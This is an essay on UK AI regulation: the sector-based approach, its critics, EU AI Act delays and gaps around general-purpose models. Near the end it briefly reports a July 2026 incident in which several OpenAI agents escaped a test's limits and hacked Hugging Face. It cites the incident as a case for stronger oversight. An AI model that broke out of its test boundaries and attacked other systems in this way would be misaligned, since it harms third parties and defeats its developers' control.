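The white paper appeared in March 2023, under Rishi Sunak's government. Ministers reduced the six principles to five by folding technical security into safety, and kept transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest harmful outcomes in much the same form. They still did not want to legislate at first. But some regulators had said they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them later, unless monitoring showed that this was unnecessary. It also planned a central team to keep a register of AI risks and look for gaps between regulators. Sunak's government left office without creating the duty. In June 2026, Lord Harper, who had served in that government, was still calling for a short law to create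 it.

In the EU, the bans in the 2024 Act took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The high-risk rules have been much slower to arrive. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow. They published the first only in October 2026.

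EU legislators therefore postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for recruitment and other listed uses, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. More than five years after the Commission published its draft, a company selling software that ranks job applicants still has few AI-specific duties in the UK or the EU.

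The delay gives some support to Philp's view that detailed rules are hard to put into practice, but it does not mean that the EU now favours light-touch regulation. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, notes that the Omnibus makes things simpler for smaller organisations but also extends restrictions on harmful uses, including intimate deepfakes made without consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU is still over-regulating high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

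By the June 2026 Lords debate, the UK's Labour government had still not introduced its promised rules for developers of the most powerful models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, said that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", by regulators who understood their sectors. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. Philp would have had few objections to this approach. When Lord Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, Lloyd talked about the balance between consistency and context but did not answer that part of his question.

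Ministers have since sent mixed signals about legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave in October as minister for AI, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month the government proposed a clause for its cyber security bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

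On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have such models independently tested before release. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes a plan to seek common safeguards through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated AI law. Reynolds was worried that strict rules would cut off the UK's access to the best models, whereas Philp had hoped that light rules would give British technology an advantage.

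### Alignment with the EU, and Northern Ireland

Philp's argument resurfaced inside a Labour government in spring 2026. In April the press obtained a plan for legislation that would let ministers adopt EU laws without full parliamentary approval, as part of closer economic ties with the EU. Chandler's *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (2026) reports that technology ministers briefed against the plan, and that AI regulation was among their main concerns. An unnamed source said the UK's "more laissez-faire approach is seen to have attracted investment". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had long made a similar case in public. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* quotes her as saying that a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach gave Britain "a real edge".

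British companies raised £7.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so investors were not put off. It is as hard to tell whether regulation attracted them as it was in 2022. The EU's high-risk rules had not yet started to apply, so any effect on investment must have come from firms anticipating them, or from other EU laws.

The UK is not entirely free to choose its own AI rules in Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework, which revised the Northern Ireland Protocol in 2023, still covers machinery, though not recruitment software. In 2021 the European Scrutiny Committee thought the AI duties for machinery would probably need the UK's consent. The Omnibus changes the legal route by amending the EU's machinery regulation, which is already on the Northern Ireland list. The Commission is expected to use that regulation to introduce requirements similar to the AI Act's by August 2028, but only for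 machinery that uses AI as a safety component and already falls under the rules on third-party assessment.

On 6 August 2026 the Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee opened an inquiry into the change. It asked the government whether applying the new rules, or refusing to, would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The Cabinet Office replied that if the rules applied, it expected no significant effect on machinery moving between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. If they did not, Northern Irish manufacturers would still have to meet them to sell in the EU, and might struggle to get the CE mark they need even to sell in Northern Ireland. Under a procedure called the Stormont brake, 30 Assembly members from at least two parties can ask the UK government to stop an amended EU law from applying in Northern Ireland.

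## What did digital-rights and safety critics object, and what are the replies?

Most of the critics addressed the government's approach without naming Philp. Two of the main challenges came while he was in office: a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute in November 2021 and a House of Lords debate in May 2022. The others came after he left, once the July 2022 policy paper and the 2023 white paper had set out definite proposals. Other ministers signed off both papers, but the criticisms still bear on his argument because the papers relied on existing regulators, as he had recommended.

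### The Lords debate of May 2022

On 25 May 2022, six weeks before Philp resigned, peers debated *No Room for Complacency*, a Lords report from December 2020 that followed up an earlier inquiry into AI. This courteous debate was the main parliamentary challenge to the government's approach while he was in office. Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that republishes parliamentary records, has the transcript.

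The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke first, had chaired the original inquiry. In 2018 it advised against a blanket law on AI, and ministers had relied on that advice ever since. He now thought the country needed "some horizontality", or rules that apply across sectors, particularly on accountability and transparency. He wanted regulation to include standards for risk assessment, auditing and monitoring of AI systems, and he pointed out that the EU's law would force the UK to conform to some extent anyway. He said the trade body techUK, which disliked technology-specific regulation, was also urging the government to consider a system's entire life cycle.

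Other speakers were closer to Philp's position. Lord Evans of Weardale chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which had concluded in 2020 that a "dispersed vertical model" would suit most areas. He expected AI to reach every part of the economy, so each industry would have to manage it as part of its ordinary business. The Bishop of Oxford also favoured separate approaches in each field, but said the country still lacked a robust body to coordinate them. Lord Bilimoria, president of the employers' group the CBI, wanted sector-specific technical standards for AI.

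The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond drew a different lesson from genetically modified food, Philp's favourite example of over-regulation. He said Britain had involved the public in a long inquiry into IVF, and people came to see the technology as a good thing, but nobody had done the same for modified food.

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for DCMS, promised an approach "tailored to context" and proportionate to AI's actual impact on people. He said the government was considering whether it needed cross-cutting principles, and whether to go further than the DRCF in coordinating regulators. DCMS published its six principles less than eight weeks later. They gave Clement-Jones some of the cross-sector approach he wanted, but not the binding standards he had asked for.

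### Gaps between regulators

In November 2021 Philp agreed before a Lords committee that some uses of AI did not fit existing regulation. Six days later the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made the same point at length in *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021), which drew on two workshops it had held that spring with academics, regulators, civil servants and campaigners. Farmer and Parker argued that AI systems often straddle regulators' remits or "fall through the gaps in between them". A regulator may not know it should step in, because the systems are opaque and the law rarely makes developers disclose where they operate. They thought no existing regime, whether for medicine, finance or product safety, could cover AI without substantial changes.

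Farmer and Parker would have kept the sector regulators, each of which would write a code of practice for its own field. They also proposed statutory rules that would apply in every sector and a central function to oversee them. This is close to the model Philp had praised for online safety, and he never explained why it would not work for AI.

Jess Whittlestone made a milder version of the objection the day after the July 2022 paper came out. She was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks. She told Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that relying on existing regulators "has some advantages", since one set of rules was unlikely to suit every use of AI. But she warned that important areas could be missed, and wanted an overarching body to watch for such gaps.

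The best reply is that a general law has gaps too. Gikay (2024), a law lecturer at Brunel University London, makes this case against the EU AI Act in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism*, objecting to its closed list of high-risk uses. The list covers software that assesses the risk an individual migrant poses, but not software that forecasts migration from a whole region, which a government might use to intercept boats. It probably also misses the software banks use to spot money laundering, which could discriminate against customers of a particular religion or origin. In a study he cites, it was unclear whether 40 of 100 AI systems were high-risk. Gikay doubts that the Commission would add missing uses quickly enough.

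He also sees an advantage in having several sector regulators, because a mistake by one does less damage than a misguided policy that a single authority applies to everybody.

Gikay's examples are good, but an omission from a published list is at least easy to spot. Without a list, somebody has to look for the gaps, which is why Whittlestone wanted a body with that job. The regulators have since come to a similar view. In February 2026, officials from the ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI.

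The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that some people harmed by AI would have no redress. It also thought that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to prevent harm. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain.

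### Principles without legal force

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the AI policy paper both appeared on 18 July 2022. Open Rights Group (2022), a digital-rights campaign group, considered them together in its response of 30 September, nearly three months after Philp left his post.

According to Open Rights Group, the bill would limit Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions to those using especially sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO and others had instead asked the government to extend the safeguards to decisions in which a person plays some part, and it had promised to deal with their requests in the AI white paper. It then announced that the white paper would set out non-binding principles. Ministers were therefore cutting back an existing right while offering nothing enforceable in its place. The group also asked how a regulator could apply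 a principle with no statute behind it.

This criticism applies to Philp more directly than most, because he had promoted the data reforms as minister. In the May debate, Clement-Jones had already called them "a backward step".

Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told GRC World Forums, a trade publisher on governance and compliance, that the six principles were "pretty much mom and apple pie for AI regulation". She objected partly on commercial grounds, saying that the EU, Brazil, Canada and China all thought they needed legislation to produce AI that people would trust and buy, while the UK had apparently decided that it did not. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, so that example has not held up. Mariano delli Santi of Open Rights Group added that British firms might build products to weak domestic standards and then find them illegal abroad.

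Supporters of the government's approach valued its flexibility. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, point out that official bodies can revise guidance without waiting for Parliament. The College of Policing, for example, issued national guidance on live facial recognition, based on existing data protection and human rights law. Meanwhile, EU legislators had to rewrite their draft to deal with large language models. But Roberts and colleagues note that guidance protects people only as well as the law it is based on, which is largely Open Rights Group's point.

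Open Rights Group warned that sector-by-sector rules might turn out like American privacy law, which has separate statutes for areas such as video rentals and children's websites. Gikay agrees that the American system works badly, but argues that it developed partly by accident, while the UK was planning its coordination in advance. His defence assumes, however, that the law would bind regulators to common principles and create a central AI authority. A bill to do this was before the Lords when he was writing, but it never became law. He is therefore defending a stronger system than the one the UK has, and he says the framework would be "critically inadequate" without a statutory footing.

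Parliament loosened Article 22 in 2025, under a Labour government, much as Open Rights Group had feared. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the change had "decimated" people's protections. Her description is too strong, given the safeguards that remain.

Finance should be the easiest case for Philp's approach, because its regulators are experienced and have clear powers. Yet in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that financial firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI. HFW's *AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary, adds that the committee thought this might put firms off adopting AI. Philp had presented light regulation as a help to business, but firms that are unsure of the rules are not getting much of that help. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons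 Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the committee also heard concerns about opaque credit and insurance decisions and misleading financial advice from AI search engines. The Bank of England denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

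### Money, staff and powers

Relying on existing regulators will work only if they are able to regulate AI. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), a study for the government by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found "significant readiness gaps" and proposed a shared hub of expertise. Regulators would join the hub voluntarily, and a respected neutral organisation would run it. Whittlestone also suggested a central pool of AI specialists that regulators could draw on.

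In June 2023, an MP asked Philp, by then a Home Office minister, how much each of the department's regulators spent on regulating AI, how many staff worked on it, and whether they planned to increase their resources. In his reply of 16 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2023), Philp said he could not provide the figures because of "difficulties in being able to disaggregate" spending on AI from other spending, but that the department would talk to the regulators about the capacity they needed.

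The explanation is plausible, because regulators who treat AI as part of their ordinary work, as Lord Evans recommended, have little reason to count it separately. But the white paper had given them the job of regulating AI eleven weeks earlier, and the Home Office could not say what its own regulators were spending on it. Officials probably drafted the reply, and it covers only one department, so it would be unfair to conclude much about Philp from it.

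Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC and is listed as a witness in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), said in February 2026 that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she put at a 35 per cent cut. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators thought the law was largely adequate for dealing with discrimination by AI, but that they lacked the capacity to enforce it and so mostly reacted to harm after it had happened. Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but a budget frozen for more than a decade makes the complaint credible. According to Roberts and colleagues, the EHRC produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021.

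Critics also questioned the regulators' powers, since none of Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC can require a company to get approval before it launches an AI product. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. Regulating AI like medicines would be much stricter than the EU's law.

The best evidence for Philp's case is what some regulators had already achieved. In 2015 the FCA launched a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with real data. The ICO later ran one for products that use personal data. Roberts and colleagues note that many other countries copied the idea and that the EU promoted it in its draft AI Act. They also praise the CDEI's work on AI assurance, for which Philp had written the foreword. They think the UK was paying more attention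 than the EU to creating a market for audits, but worry that firms might use weak audits to look more ethical than they are.

Existing regulators can be inventive, at least when they have the resources. The FCA and the ICO get most of their income from fees paid by the organisations they regulate, while the EHRC depends on government funding. Roberts and colleagues doubted that other regulators would get the support they needed from a government so keen on deregulation.

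Labour has kept the sector-based approach but changed what it asks of regulators. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that the Conservatives' white paper expected regulators to use their enforcement powers, whereas Labour's AI action plan encourages them to promote innovation in their sectors. This adds to the work of regulators that already have too few staff to enforce the law.

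### General-purpose AI

Sector regulators usually deal with AI once it is in use, for example in a bank or a hospital. Large language models raise problems earlier. A developer trains one model, and thousands of businesses may build it into their products. If the model has a flaw, each regulator sees only the cases in its own field, and none has the general task of checking how the developer built and tested the model. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help with cyber attacks, exist before any business adopts it.

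Roberts and Floridi (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, raised this objection in *AI regulation in the UK* in April 2023, nine months after Philp left. They saw a lot of merit in the sector-based approach because they thought it would make little sense for one regulator to check a medical device and another to check the AI inside it. But they doubted that individual regulators could deal with models whose effects ranged from competition to disinformation, and they wanted Parliament to give the white paper's principles legal force immediately.

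In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace how the gap came about. In July 2022 the government's stated aim was to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". After ChatGPT appeared that November, many people concluded that this was not enough. In February 2024 the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but introduced none. Because they think sector regulation is incomplete rather than wrong, Ritchie and colleagues propose keeping the existing regulators and adding a flexible one for the most advanced AI development.

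It would be harsh to blame Philp for not foreseeing ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost five months after he resigned. The European Commission's draft had much the same weakness. But there had been some warning. Clement-Jones opened the May 2022 debate by mentioning Gato, a new model from the London company DeepMind that could perform 604 different tasks. When the problem became obvious, EU legislators already had a draft law they could amend, while the UK did not.

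The UK did respond in another way, setting up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. It gave the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, £100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said it "moves as quickly as a tech startup". This is impressive for a system that has no legal powers and relies on companies to cooperate. But in November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. Among other things, the government cannot demand access to a model before its release, make developers report serious incidents or halt a deployment.

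An incident in July 2026 showed why that might matter. Several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The harm happened during the developer's own testing, before anyone had used the agents in a particular sector. The incident also weakens one of Open Rights Group's arguments. In 2022 the group called it "highly questionable" that AI systems could act in ways nobody had programmed or foreseen, and blamed most misbehaviour on human negligence or intent.

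Ministers have since softened their position somewhat. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said in September that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. Their main argument against a new law is now a practical one about keeping access to foreign models, which Reynolds made in December. He also pointed out that the most advanced AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

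The committee agrees that most leading developers are beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and it wants an international convention as well as domestic legislation. A British law on testing would probably not have stopped an American company's agents from attacking an American platform. Reynolds's argument is less convincing against a duty to report serious incidents, which would cost developers little and is unlikely to drive them out of the British market.
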